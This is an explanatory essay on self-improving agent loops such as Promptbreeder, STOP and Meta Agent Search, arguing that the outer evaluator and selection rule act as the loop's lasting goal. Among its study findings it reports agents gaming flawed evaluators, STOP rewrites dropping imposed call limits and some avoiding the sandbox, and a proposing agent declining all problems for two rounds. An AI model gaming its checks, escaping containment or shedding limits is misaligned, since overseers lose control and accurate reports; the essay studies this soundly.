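# The outer evaluator as the objective of self-improving agent loops

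## What a self-improving agent loop is, and the claim about its goal

A self-improving agent is an AI system that rewrites part of itself and then continues running as the rewritten version. I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that could design more capable successors, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed concrete algorithms for self-improvement from 1987 onward. In the 2020s, large language models became good enough at reading and writing code to do the rewriting themselves.

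It is hard to say what the goal of such a system is. An ordinary program's purpose can be identified from its instructions, but a self-improving system keeps replacing its own, so the next version may not contain the same ones. One answer is that the lasting goal lies outside the system, in the test that decides which versions are kept. Researchers have stated parts of this answer in separate papers, and whether those parts fit together needs to be checked against particular systems.

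### The loop

Nearly all of these systems combine a foundation model (a large pretrained language model) with a scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent). Many papers call the scaffold a "harness". In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the pair as (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. They count only a lasting change to θ or Σ as self-improvement, so notes that an agent makes during one task and then discards do not qualify. The loops discussed here rewrite only Σ.

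The rewriting follows a routine, the improvement loop, which fits in five steps:

1. Take a stored version of the agent, the parent.
2. Alter a copy of it. A meta agent, which may be a separate agent or a part of the parent, reads the code and past results and writes the change.
3. Score the copy. An evaluator runs it on a set of tasks, checks the results and returns a number.
4. Store the copy with its score in an archive, or throw it away.
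5. Use the scores to choose the next parent, and go back to step 1.

The selection rule is whatever governs steps 4 and 5. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a version in which the score is an average over a fixed list of tasks, so an agent that passes 30 of 50 pass-or-fail tasks gets 0.6. Every scored agent goes into the archive and stays available as a parent, so a mediocre agent with one good idea can still have descendants much later. The simplest loops have no archive. *Rehearse* (2026) describes one that proposes a change to a training program, runs the training, and keeps the change if the metric improves.

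The loop may reject most of what the language model writes in step 2. In the main run of *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the system proposed 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven.

### What the loop may rewrite

Every loop has an editable part and a fixed part. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the editable part into four components: the code that selects which parts of its own history the model sees, the code that sets turn limits and breaks repetitive loops, the interface through which the model runs commands and edits files, and the checks that the agent runs on its work before it stops. In the paper's formulation, the fixed part consists of the model's weights and an external, read-only verifier that returns 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. The selection rule is usually fixed too.

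The agent's own checks are separate from the verifier. An agent may well rewrite the way it tests a patch before submitting it, but the verifier still grades the patch the same way.

Designers keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach because, as *L3M* (2026) explains, an agent that can change the evaluator can raise its score without improving the system. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes one way to enforce this boundary. Before grading a candidate, the system checks that the edit touches at most 12 files, all in permitted folders, and that the protected files are byte-for-byte identical to the originals.

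The evaluator is "fixed" in the sense that the loop cannot change it. People can still edit it, and sometimes have to, so an evaluator can outlast every prompt in the system and still change. In Wang's (2026) *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, coding agents rewrote the skills of a simulated kitchen robot over 123 rounds, while only humans could change the evaluators, the acceptance tests, the memory and the description of the robot's hardware. Humans made 113 repairs to these parts, about twice the number of skill changes that the loop accepted.

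### A score is not yet a goal

A scoring function affects an improvement loop only through the selection rule, which determines which versions the loop builds on. Suppose the evaluator counts correct answers. If the rule keeps the versions with the highest counts, later versions will tend to answer better. If it keeps those with the lowest counts, the same evaluator will help produce an agent that is reliably wrong. If it picks versions at random, the scores have no effect.

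*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluate-and-select" as requiring that task results influence which agents or lineages the loop keeps, expands or tests further. The selection rule need not pick a single winner. It may involve chance, and it may weigh novelty or cost alongside the results. In *Infinity Machine*, the system treats a gain of more than 0.3 as suspect and sets the candidate aside for a human to review. A higher score is therefore better only up to a point, and the scoring function alone does not reveal this limit. Saying that the goal lies in the evaluator is shorthand for saying that it lies in the evaluator together with a rule that acts on its score.

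### Four things that people call the goal

It is hard to say what a self-improving agent's goal is, partly because "goal" is used in at least four ways here. An invented example is a company that runs an improvement loop on an agent that answers customers' questions.

| What someone might call the goal | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| The words in the prompt | "Answer the customer's question correctly." |
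| The score | Fewer words per reply is better |
| The intended aim | Customers leave with their problem solved |
| The foundation model's own tendency | Long, polite replies |

All four differ, and the agent can run perfectly well in that condition.

The wording of a prompt may have little effect on an agent's behaviour. Shah and Kathrotia tested a method that improves a coding agent only by adding written rules. The first rule it produced forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. On twenty tasks from a code repository that the method had not seen, the number of runs that ended without a proper check rose from three (15%) to six (30%). An increase this small may be noise, but the rule did not stop the agent from finishing without a proper check.

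In Wang's kitchen, the score diverged from the intended aim. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. That test was inaccurate, and the loop optimised for its error too. The robot's approach skill came to park the base so that the object lay on the sphere's surface, within a millimetre in hundreds of recorded successes, and the grasps that followed could not reach it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first described in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) quotes Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

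What the foundation model itself tends to pursue is the hardest of the four to identify. It comes from pretraining and tuning, before the loop starts, and it shows up in the changes the model proposes. *Subjective functions* (2025) draws a related contrast between objectives set from outside and objectives that depend on features of the agent itself, with expected prediction error as its worked example of the second kind. A language model's habits are not a formal objective of that kind, but the contrast is a reminder that an outside score need not be the only source of direction in a loop.

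### The claim in three parts

The claim is that the score, together with the rule that acts on it, functions as a lasting goal because it persists, steers the loop and corrects it.

The evaluator persists even if the loop replaces all of the agent's prompts and code. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish what they call bounded self-refinement by its fixed, external evaluator, and they find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey fall into this category. They contrast it with open-ended self-improvement, where the system also modifies the criteria for improvement. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) moves in that direction by changing the evaluator during the search, so it will be a hard case for the claim that the evaluator persists.

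"The score steers" means that different scores lead to different agents from the same starting point. This is the most substantive part of the claim, because persistence alone doesn't make something a goal; a plaque on the server would persist too.

The evaluator also corrects the loop, because a change that lowers the score tends to be discarded, whatever reason the language model gave for making it. *DarwinX* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule, keeping an edit only if the agent solves something new and still solves what it solved before. Correction matters because of drift, the change over generations in what the versions say, do or are selected for. The evaluator in a modern loop does work that a human did for EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to the survey by Ren and colleagues, EURISKO's success depended heavily on a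 user who read the output and pruned the unproductive drift by hand.

The qualifier "tend to" is needed because scores are noisy, and a bad change can get through by luck. When Wang's system re-ran simulated trials in which an old and a new skill had given different results, nearly half of the differences failed to reproduce. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examined two methods in which agents improve by accumulating written memories, and found that a self-improving loop can amplify the noise already present in the evaluation. Even if the score were perfectly reliable, the loop would not correct a change that made the agent worse without affecting the score.

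### The replacement test

One can test whether the score or the text determines where the loop ends up by changing each in turn while keeping the other fixed.

Two runs of the same loop can produce very different agents if their evaluators differ. Suppose both runs start with the prompt "Answer the question" and use the same language model to write variants and the same selection rule to keep the better ones. In the first run, the evaluator counts correct answers to a hundred quiz questions, and after some generations the prompt tells the agent to work step by step and check its arithmetic. In the second, the evaluator counts the words in the answers and gives higher scores to shorter ones. "Reply with one word" beats the original prompt, and then "Reply with nothing" beats that, because an empty answer has no words.

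The other half of the test goes back to counting correct answers but starts the loop from the prompt "Answer in as few words as possible." If the loop again arrives at careful, step-by-step work, the starting prompt made little difference. If it stays stuck among terse prompts, each slightly better than the last, the starting prompt mattered a good deal. This example is invented, so it can't show which would happen.

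Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, provide a mathematical model in which the answer is clear. They reduce an agent's behaviour to a single number f, the probability of choosing one action over another, and give the evaluator a target value. In each generation the agent produces random variants that lie between its present behaviour and the target, the evaluator picks the closest, and learning closes a further fraction λ of the remaining distance. It follows that

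new distance to target = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU) × old distance,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how far a variant can reach and U is the luckiest of the random draws, each between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and a typical draw of U = 0.5, the distance shrinks by about a third per generation. Start at f = 0.4 with a target of 0.6, and ten such generations bring the behaviour to about 0.596. Move the target to 0.2, change nothing else, and the same ten generations end at about 0.204. The starting point drops out in the long run. The search also closes in on a mistaken target exactly as fast as on the correct one, and extra variants only get it there sooner.

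This result depends partly on how Lo and Zhao set up their model. Every variant is a step toward the target, so the search can't get stuck, and the model contains no text that could steer the search elsewhere. Real loops contain plenty of such text, including the meta agent's instructions, which in many systems stay fixed for the whole run, as the evaluator does. Wang found that the proposing agent was very sensitive to these instructions. After a paragraph warned that the tests would reject narrow repairs, the agent declined every problem for two rounds. A different paragraph, explaining that rejected attempts feed into later ones, coincided with a return to real edits. These are coincidences in a single long run, not results of a controlled comparison, but they mean that "keep the score and change the texts" has to cover the meta agent's instructions as well as the agent's opening prompt.

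The same applies to the foundation model. Shah and Kathrotia report that different models, starting from the same scaffold and tasks, produce different fixes, each suited to the model's own weaknesses. One adds a device to break repetitive loops, and another adds a reviewer for hasty patches. The resulting agents differ in code but may behave much alike on the tasks, so whether the loops "ended up" in different places depends on which of these is compared. The claim about steering is most plausible for behaviour on whatever the evaluator measures, and much weaker for everything else in the agent.

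The claim does not apply to some loops. The paper by Ren, Rong and colleagues presents a system called ELITE, which writes several modifications of the same parent agent, has the language model read them all, and combines the ones that seem compatible. It uses no task scores in this process, only automatic checks that the new code is valid and runs. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, ELITE improved from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which does select by score, reached 86.7%. Because the benchmark only measured ELITE's improvement, the system would have built the same agent if the researchers had used a different test, apart from randomness in the model's output.

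## Promptbreeder: the instructions evolve and the fitness test stays

Unlike ELITE, which improved without a score, Promptbreeder relies on one in every generation. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it in 2023. It makes a good first case because nearly everything it rewrites is short text, so anyone can read how the instructions changed while the test stayed the same. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) groups it with the evolutionary prompt optimisers, programs that keep a population of prompts, vary them and copy the better ones. Promptbreeder is unusual because it also evolves the instructions for varying the prompts.

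### How a prompt reproduces

The system evolves units, each usually made up of two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The task-prompts guide the foundation model through a question: the model reads the question with the first task-prompt and writes some working, then reads that working with the second task-prompt and gives its answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, write the rewriting step as

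P′ = LLM(M + P),

where P is the task-prompt, M is the mutation-prompt, the plus sign joins two pieces of text, and LLM(…) is whatever the language model writes next. Mutation-prompts change in the same way:

M′ = LLM(H + M),

where H is a fixed instruction to summarise and improve whatever follows it.

A run on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, goes like this:

1. A person writes a one-line problem description: "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral."
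2. The system joins this line to a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and the model continues the text. The continuation becomes a task-prompt. Repeating this fills a population of 50 units.
3. Each unit answers 100 questions drawn at random from the training set. Its fitness, which is its score, is the share it gets right.
4. Two units meet in a tournament. The one with the higher score stays, and a mutated copy of it overwrites the other.
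5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for 20 to 30 generations, and in each generation the whole population pairs off at random.

Promptbreeder changes only the prompts. The model's weights, the training questions with their answers, and the tournament rule stay fixed. Mutation-prompts are not scored themselves during the run. A mutation-prompt survives if the task-prompts in its unit win, so the system rewards skill at making variants only indirectly.

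Fernando and colleagues count nine mutation operators, which fall into five classes. The system picks one at random, with equal odds, whenever a winner reproduces. (Their descriptions cover ten procedures, but crossover is an extra that has a 10% chance of following another operator.)

| Class | What its operators do |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Write a new task-prompt, either from the problem description alone ("zero-order") or by applying the mutation-prompt to the parent ("first-order") |
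| Estimation of distribution | Continue a list of task-prompts: the population in random order, the population sorted by score, or the past champions of one lineage |
| Hypermutation | Write a new mutation-prompt, from the problem description or from the old mutation-prompt, and apply it at once |
| Lamarckian mutation | Show the model working that led to correct answers, and have it guess the instruction behind them |
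| Crossover and shuffling | Bring in a task-prompt from another unit, with better odds for high scorers, or replace the worked examples that some units carry |

Promptbreeder does not show the language model the numeric scores. In early experiments that included them, the model seemed unable to interpret them and just copied prompts from the list. The scores still affect what the model writes, because they determine the order of one list of prompts and the odds that a prompt is chosen for crossover. The Lamarckian operator relies on the evaluator more directly, since it uses only working marked correct against the answer key. The evaluator therefore has some influence over which variants are created, as well as which survive.

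### The winning prompt

Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model of the time, without worked examples in the prompt. That figure is now only of historical interest. A rival method, OPRO, had reached 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Promptbreeder's winning unit had odder task-prompts. The first was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, and the second was empty.

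It is hard to find a goal in that word, which doesn't mention maths or correctness and isn't even an instruction. The version of PaLM 2-L in these experiments had no training in following instructions, so it simply continued text. The prompt plausibly works because the heading "Solution" usually comes before a worked solution in a textbook. The question stated the problem, and the system always added the fixed string "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the end of the second prompt. The winning prompt could drop the problem description's request for an arabic numeral because this string also made it. Only the answer key recorded what counted as a right answer.

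Some evolved prompts contain instructions that would be harmful if the model obeyed them. In the conference version of the paper, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2024) also ran the system with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first of the two winning task-prompts ended with an instruction to "provide the final answer in Arabic numeral format as 71", which would make a model that took it literally answer 71 every time. The second recommended "taking breaks as needed". Together they scored 63.9% on the test questions, against 53% for a standard step-by-step prompt. The advice about breaks probably came from a hand-written mutation-prompt that suggests a short rest. It was presumably useless, but the unit containing it still won tournaments.

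Strange prompts have also performed well outside Promptbreeder. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) describes a method that evolves prompts by deleting random tokens, and the resulting "unnatural language" consistently outperformed human-designed prompts.

Task-prompts drifted furthest when units also carried worked examples. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, one pair of task-prompts became "The mutant" and "mutant". Fernando and colleagues report that task-prompts often "drift into nonsense" in this setting because the worked examples matter more to the score. Changing a task-prompt's wording had little effect on the score, so the evaluator did little to select against nonsense.

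Evolution can also produce a prompt that states the task at length. For classifying hate speech, the winning pair, a long definition followed by criteria for applying it, scored 89%, against 80% for a hand-written one-line prompt. So an evolved prompt may describe the goal when that helps the score, but this isn't guaranteed.

### New ways of making variants, no new ways of judging them

An appendix to the 2023 paper lists the ways in which Promptbreeder acts on itself, then names a "critical aspect" in which it does not. Promptbreeder keeps finding new ways to write variants, but it judges them for the whole run with the fitness function that people supplied at the start. Fernando and colleagues present this as a shortcoming compared with human thought. They don't claim that the system's goal lies in the fitness function. Their remark does establish that the evaluator persists, at least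 for this system. Every prompt in the original population may disappear during a run, but the last generation still faces the same test as the first. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does not require the evaluator to stay fixed.

Many later systems have also kept the fitness test fixed. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compares how well language models write new prompts, scoring every prompt with one frozen evaluator model and a fixed metric for each task.

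The same appendix reports that when the researchers fed a model's output back into it with no other context, the text either wandered off or got stuck in a repeating pattern. This is what one would expect if the fitness test keeps Promptbreeder on course, but the setup also left out the problem description, so it can't show whether the test or the description prevents these failures.

A baseline in the 2024 version of Promptbreeder isolates the effect of selection better. It generates 2,000 prompts with the usual starting procedure but does not evolve them. On GSM8K it scored 65.5%, more than 18 points below the full system, which used the same model and starting texts. Building on the higher-scoring prompts evidently mattered a great deal there. On the other seven benchmarks, the full system led by at most 4.3 points. Repeated selection adds little where the starting procedure already produces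 good prompts.

### How a noisy test can steer

A score based on 100 random questions is a rough measurement. Suppose that prompt A would answer 80% of all the questions correctly and prompt B would answer 84%, and that each is scored on its own random batch. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) ≈ 0.054.

The true gap of 0.04 is about 0.74 standard deviations of the difference between the two measured scores. Under a normal approximation that ignores ties, the worse prompt wins about 23% of these tournaments.

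Selection still works, because the same bias operates in every tournament. In a population of 25 copies of A and 25 of B with no mutation, whenever an A meets a B, B replaces A with probability 0.77 and A replaces B with probability 0.23. B's share of the population, b, grows on average by about 0.54 × b(1 − b) per generation. Starting from 50%, it reaches roughly 63%, 76%, 86%, 92% and 96% over five generations. Even a single copy of B among 49 copies of A has about a 70% chance of eventually taking over (1 − 0.23/0.77), compared with 2% if coin flips decided the tournaments.

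Luck helps A in some batches and B in others, so over many tournaments it mostly cancels out. The four-point gap always favours B, so its effects add up as long as the test stays the same. If the evaluator rewarded accuracy in one generation and brevity in the next, much of the progress could be undone.

Small differences are harder to select for. Between prompts with true accuracies of 83% and 84%, the worse one wins about 42% of the time, and a single copy of the better one has only a 26% chance of taking over. If two prompts are equally good, one will still take over eventually, but which one is random. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, treat this random drift as an important characteristic of selection methods. Drift is one possible explanation for how useless phrases spread through a population.

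Promptbreeder keeps the pool of questions and the marking method constant but changes the batch every time. Scoring every prompt on the same small set of questions would have reduced the noise, but Fernando and colleagues decided against it because the prompts might then generalise poorly to new questions. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026), which also changes the model's weights, takes a middle course: it scores all the prompts in one iteration on the same batch and uses only their relative order. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) also relies on order. It has the cheapest available model score the prompts and then uses the winner on a stronger one, reasoning that the test need only rank prompts well enough to guide selection.

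A tournament selects for winning, which is slightly different from having a high average, so the selection rule has to count as part of the goal. According to *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (2011), tournament selection has no well-defined target when fitness is noisy. For example, if one prompt always scores 60 and another scores 59 four times out of five and 90 the rest of the time, the second has the higher average, about 65, but loses 80% of their tournaments. This is unlikely to matter much in Promptbreeder, because scores on 100 random questions scatter fairly evenly around the true accuracy.

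### The problem description is fixed text too

Promptbreeder's problem description complicates the claim that the lasting goal lies in the outside test and not in any instruction. The description is an instruction that the loop never edits, so it persists for the whole run, just as the evaluator does.

The problem description also stays in use. One zero-order operator joins it to the words "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as a new task-prompt, ignoring everything that has evolved so far. Another uses the description to write a new mutation-prompt. The nine operators are equally likely, so these two account for about two in nine reproductions. Fernando and colleagues included the first partly so that, if evolution diverges, the system can still generate prompts close to the original task. They therefore relied on a fixed text for some of the drift correction that the claim attributes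 to the score.

The operator that writes mutation-prompts from the description was also the most productive. On GSM8K, its offspring outscored their parents 42% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the Lamarckian operator. These percentages are only a rough guide, since even an unchanged copy would often outscore its parent by luck.

An experiment in the 2024 version amounts to half of the replacement test. The researchers kept the GSM8K score and changed the problem description:

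| Problem description | Best unit at the start | Best unit after evolution |
|---|---|---|
| The accurate one | not reported | 83.9% |
| "Write some text" | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| "Write a poem" | 33.8% | 57.7% |

In the last run, the score determined the direction of change, not the description. At first, the best unit began with "Express yourself in a verse." After 2,500 evaluations, the best unit told the model to "Write working out in the answer sheet as well", and accuracy had risen by 24 points.

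But the run with the misleading description finished 26 points below the run with the accurate one. Its score of 57.7% is slightly worse than the 60.1% that the model gets without evolution when the accurate description is used as both task-prompts. The effect of the starting point was still large after 2,500 evaluations, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model it fades. The paper gives only one result for each misleading or neutral description, so it is unclear how much of the gap is luck and whether a longer run would close it.

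On the hate-speech task, Promptbreeder reached 89% with a description that mentioned hate speech and 81.6% with the description "Solve the Problem". With the second description, accuracy fell to 64.6% without the Lamarckian operator, which infers an instruction from working that reached the correct answer. So when the description left out what the task was, the answer key made up for much of the missing information.

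Nobody ran the other half of the replacement test, keeping the texts and changing the score, but an apparent mistake in the paper comes close to it. Promptbreeder lists the same problem description, which refers to a "multiple choice math word problem", for both AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, and CommonsenseQA, which asks things like where one would find a revolving door. The winning prompts for CommonsenseQA repeat the phrase, which suggests that the run did use this description. They scored 85.4%, and the unevolved description scored 85.3%. The word "math" was wrong for every question in the set but stayed in the prompts, probably because removing it would have raised the score very little. The AQuA-RAT and CommonsenseQA runs ended with different prompts, but two runs with the same test might also have done so.

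These results suggest that the description and the fitness test do different jobs. The description supplies the starting prompts and a steady stream of new ones on roughly the right subject, which has a large effect on how far a run gets with a limited budget. The fitness test determines which of those prompts multiply. Prompts that follow the description closely still tend to disappear if they score badly, and "SOLUTION" won on its score despite ignoring the description completely. But the test can only choose among prompts the model writes, and the description helps determine what those are. For Promptbreeder, then, "not in any instruction" is too strong, because a fixed instruction also directs the search.

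## STOP and ADAS: loops in which the language model reads the score

Promptbreeder used its scores in tournaments and did not show them to the language model. Other loops show the model each earlier attempt with its score and ask for a better one. OPRO, the rival method that produced the "Take a deep breath" prompt, does this by putting earlier solutions and their scores into the model's prompt at each step (*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, 2023).

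A loop can use a score to select which versions survive or become parents, or include the score in a prompt for the model to read. Many loops do both. When a loop selects by score, the selection rule determines whether high or low scores are better. When the model reads the score, the loop's direction depends partly on text and on whether the model follows it. For example, OPRO's prompt, which *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reproduces, includes the statement that "higher scores indicate better quality".

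### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a loop around a short program that they call an improver. It takes a utility function u, which turns a piece of code into a number, along with a starting solution s and a language model L. It returns a new solution,

s′ = I(u, s, L),

ideally with a much higher utility. The researchers wrote the first improver, the seed, by hand. It shows the model the current solution and a description of the utility, asks for better versions, runs the utility on each and returns the one with the highest value.

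An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also be the solution that needs improving. This only requires a utility for improvers. STOP's meta-utility runs the improver on a set D of tasks, each with its own utility and starting solution, and averages the results:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summing over the tasks (u, s) in D.

If D holds three tasks and the improver's solutions score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, its meta-utility is 0.7. In each round, the current improver receives its own code as the thing to improve:

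Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

In the main experiment, D was five identical copies of one task, which averaged out some of the randomness in the model's output. The task was learning parity with noise, in which a program is given strings of bits with labels, some of them wrong, and has to predict the labels of new strings. Average performance on new instances of the task rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

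Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, on five tasks that had not been used to develop it.

| New task | Seed improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| String Grid Distance (a programming-contest problem) | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| A modified quadratic assignment problem | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT (satisfying logical formulae) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
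| Maxcut (splitting a network to cut the most links) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The table covers a single improver, chosen because it did well, so it shows that transfer can happen but not how often. Later experiments on a system called Hyperagents tried a similar transfer with evolved meta agents.

The improver's text stayed the same across these tasks. The improver takes the utility u as an argument, so it tried to satisfy formulae in one call and to cut links in another. The only goal in its code is an instruction to raise whatever u measures. This fits the claim well, and it resembles the half of the replacement test that keeps the texts and changes the score.

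The resemblance isn't perfect, because the improver receives the utility both as a function it can run and as a description, usually the function's source code, in the model's prompt. Changing the utility therefore changes the prompt too. When the researchers replaced the source code with a plain English description, the model produced non-trivial improvements less often. The transfer test also used a finished improver, so it doesn't show that running the whole loop on Maxcut would have produced a different one. The improver works on many tasks, which is some reason to doubt that it would have.

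### STOP's direction comes from the seed

Unlike most of these loops, STOP puts its selection rule inside the improver, where the loop can rewrite it. The surrounding program accepts whatever the current improver returns, without checking that the new version beats the old one. GPT-4 proposed other rules, including one that used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck.

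An appendix analyses a closely related version of STOP and states that "nothing in our framework favors maximization over minimization except the seed". If the seed returned the candidate with the lowest utility, then, applied to itself, it would look for the improver with the lowest meta-utility, the one that makes solutions worst. That improver would be a better minimiser than the seed, and it would select an even better one. By the same logic, a maximising seed selects better maximisers. Both runs use the same evaluator û, but they move in opposite directions because one line of the seed differs.

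This is a problem for the idea that the goal lies outside the system. The goal consists of the evaluator and the rule that acts on its score, and the rule starts out as editable text. But the rule is unusually well protected, because a rewrite that stopped maximising the score would probably earn a low meta-utility, and its maximising parent would tend to reject it.

Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on model and utility calls into the seed improver, which the loop could edit. GPT-4's rewrites often dropped these limits for "simplification". When nothing enforced the limits, programs that ignored them performed better, so the improver selected those programs. An instruction in the editable part was apparently safe only while it helped the score. The researchers responded by moving the limits into the description of the utility, which the loop does not edit.

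The evaluator also needed fixes. An early version of the parity utility reported accuracies above 1,000% for programs that returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape.

A separate test measured the effect of a written warning, with no selection among the rewrites. GPT-4 produced 10,000 independent rewrites of a seed that ran candidates in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them. A simple text check flagged 0.42% of the rewrites as avoiding the sandbox. When the seed included a warning against this, the figure was 0.46%, a difference well within chance.

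Because the selection rule is part of the improver, STOP also corrects itself less reliably than a loop with a fixed rule. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a bad rewrite can make later ones worse. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved performance by at least 3%. When most proposals were harmful, the improver could select a version that simply returned its input, after which nothing improved. A fixed outer rule that compared each new improver with the previous one would have caught much of this.

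### Meta Agent Search: an archive with no culling

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, kept the meta agent fixed and let it write other agents. The title, shortened to ADAS, names a research area, and Meta Agent Search is the algorithm that the paper contributes to it:

1. The archive starts with several hand-designed agents and their scores, though it can also start empty.
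2. The meta agent, GPT-4 with a fixed prompt, reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes it as a Python function.
3. It reviews its own draft twice. The first review asks whether the design is interesting compared with those in the archive, and calls for a different one if it isn't. Both reviews look for mistakes in the code.
4. The system runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
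5. The agent joins the archive with its score, however low, and the process returns to step 2.

The best-known result comes from MGSM, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems in several languages. After 30 rounds, the search had found an agent, built on GPT-3.5, that answered 53.4% of the problems correctly. The best of seven hand-designed agents scored 39.0% by having several copies of the model debate the answer. Later work, including experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine, still used fixed meta agents of this kind as a baseline.

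No step in the algorithm discards an agent. During the search, the score has an effect only because the meta agent reads it. Somebody uses the score to select an agent only once, after the search ends. Keeping every agent preserves ideas that may become useful later. On a set of visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the best agent combined feedback techniques that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. Hu and colleagues report that these techniques did not perform well immediately, so a strict rule for discarding low-scoring agents might have removed them.

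The meta agent's prompt specifies what to do with the scores: "Your goal is to maximize the specified performance metrics by proposing interestingly new agents." The direction of the search therefore depends on the score, on this instruction and on GPT-4's compliance with it. The instruction also calls for novelty, and a design that would score well but resembles an earlier one fails the first review, even though the evaluator doesn't score novelty.

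The prompt also names and describes the benchmark and includes a sample question, so it is hard to tell how much the scores guided the search. Hu and colleagues ran separate searches on four benchmarks, and the results were partly specific to each. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the best hand-designed agent scored 65.8, three agents found by searching on maths scored between 70.4 and 71.9, and one found by searching on DROP scored 79.4. The DROP search's advantage over the maths search could come from its different scores or its different task description.

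The other material the meta agent reads also affects the outcome. Starting with an empty archive instead of one containing familiar designs raised the result on MGSM, a maths benchmark, from 53.4% to 67.5%, but led to somewhat worse results on the other three benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the familiar designs had narrowed the search in maths.

### If the instruction changed

The experiments on Meta Agent Search never varied the instruction to raise the score, so we can only infer the effect of changing it. If "maximize" became "minimize" and everything else stayed the same, a compliant model would study the archive for whatever makes agents fail and write worse ones. The scores would fall, the archive would record them accurately, and no part of the algorithm would counteract the decline. The evaluator would persist, as claimed, but the search would move away from what the designers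 wanted.

The same sabotage has a much smaller effect on a loop that discards low-scoring versions. The loop in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* draws parents from the top fifth of its pool, favoring higher scorers, and keeps only a fixed number of the best versions. If its model wrote bad candidates, most of them would be dropped. The search might make no progress, but the best stored score could not fall, because a version leaves the pool only when enough others outrank it.

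A less drastic change is to delete the instruction. GPT-4 would probably still try to raise a number labelled as accuracy, because people who report accuracies nearly always want them high. The direction of improvement would then come from the model's pretraining, one of the four things people call the goal.

The outcome is harder to predict when the prompt and the score conflict. Suppose the prompt still asked for an agent that is good at maths, but the evaluator rewarded short answers. A culling loop would move toward short answers, as in the invented quiz example. A meta agent that reads the scores could also optimise for short answers, or it could treat the metric as broken and keep working on maths. The designers might want the second response, but the score would then no longer determine what the loop improves.

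Some systems use both mechanisms. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a program-writing system from Google DeepMind, as showing the model earlier programs with their scores and also selecting parents by tournament. In such a loop, selection limits the damage when the model misreads or ignores the scores.

### How much a meta agent learns from the scores it reads

A meta agent may learn little from a list of scores, even if it tries to use them. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, using the four benchmarks from ADAS. As in ADAS, a GPT-4 model designed agents that ran on GPT-3.5. Each run lasted 30 rounds, and the conditions differed only in which earlier agents the meta agent could see. In the "cumulative" condition it saw all of them, as in ADAS. In the "parallel" condition it saw only the seven hand-designed agents that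 the archive started with, so its input was the same every round. In the "evolutionary" condition it saw the seven highest scorers so far.

In each condition, the researchers chose the agent with the highest training score and tested it on new questions. These are averages over three runs:

| What the meta agent saw | Test result, four benchmarks | Test result, MGSM only |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier agent (cumulative) | 52.2 | 41.2 |
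| The initial seven (parallel) | 55.9 | 51.8 |
| The best seven so far (evolutionary) | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| No search: best of the initial seven | 49.0 | 38.4 |

The meta agent did better when it ignored its earlier designs than when it read them all. This result casts some doubt on the algorithm's central idea, which is to learn from a growing archive.

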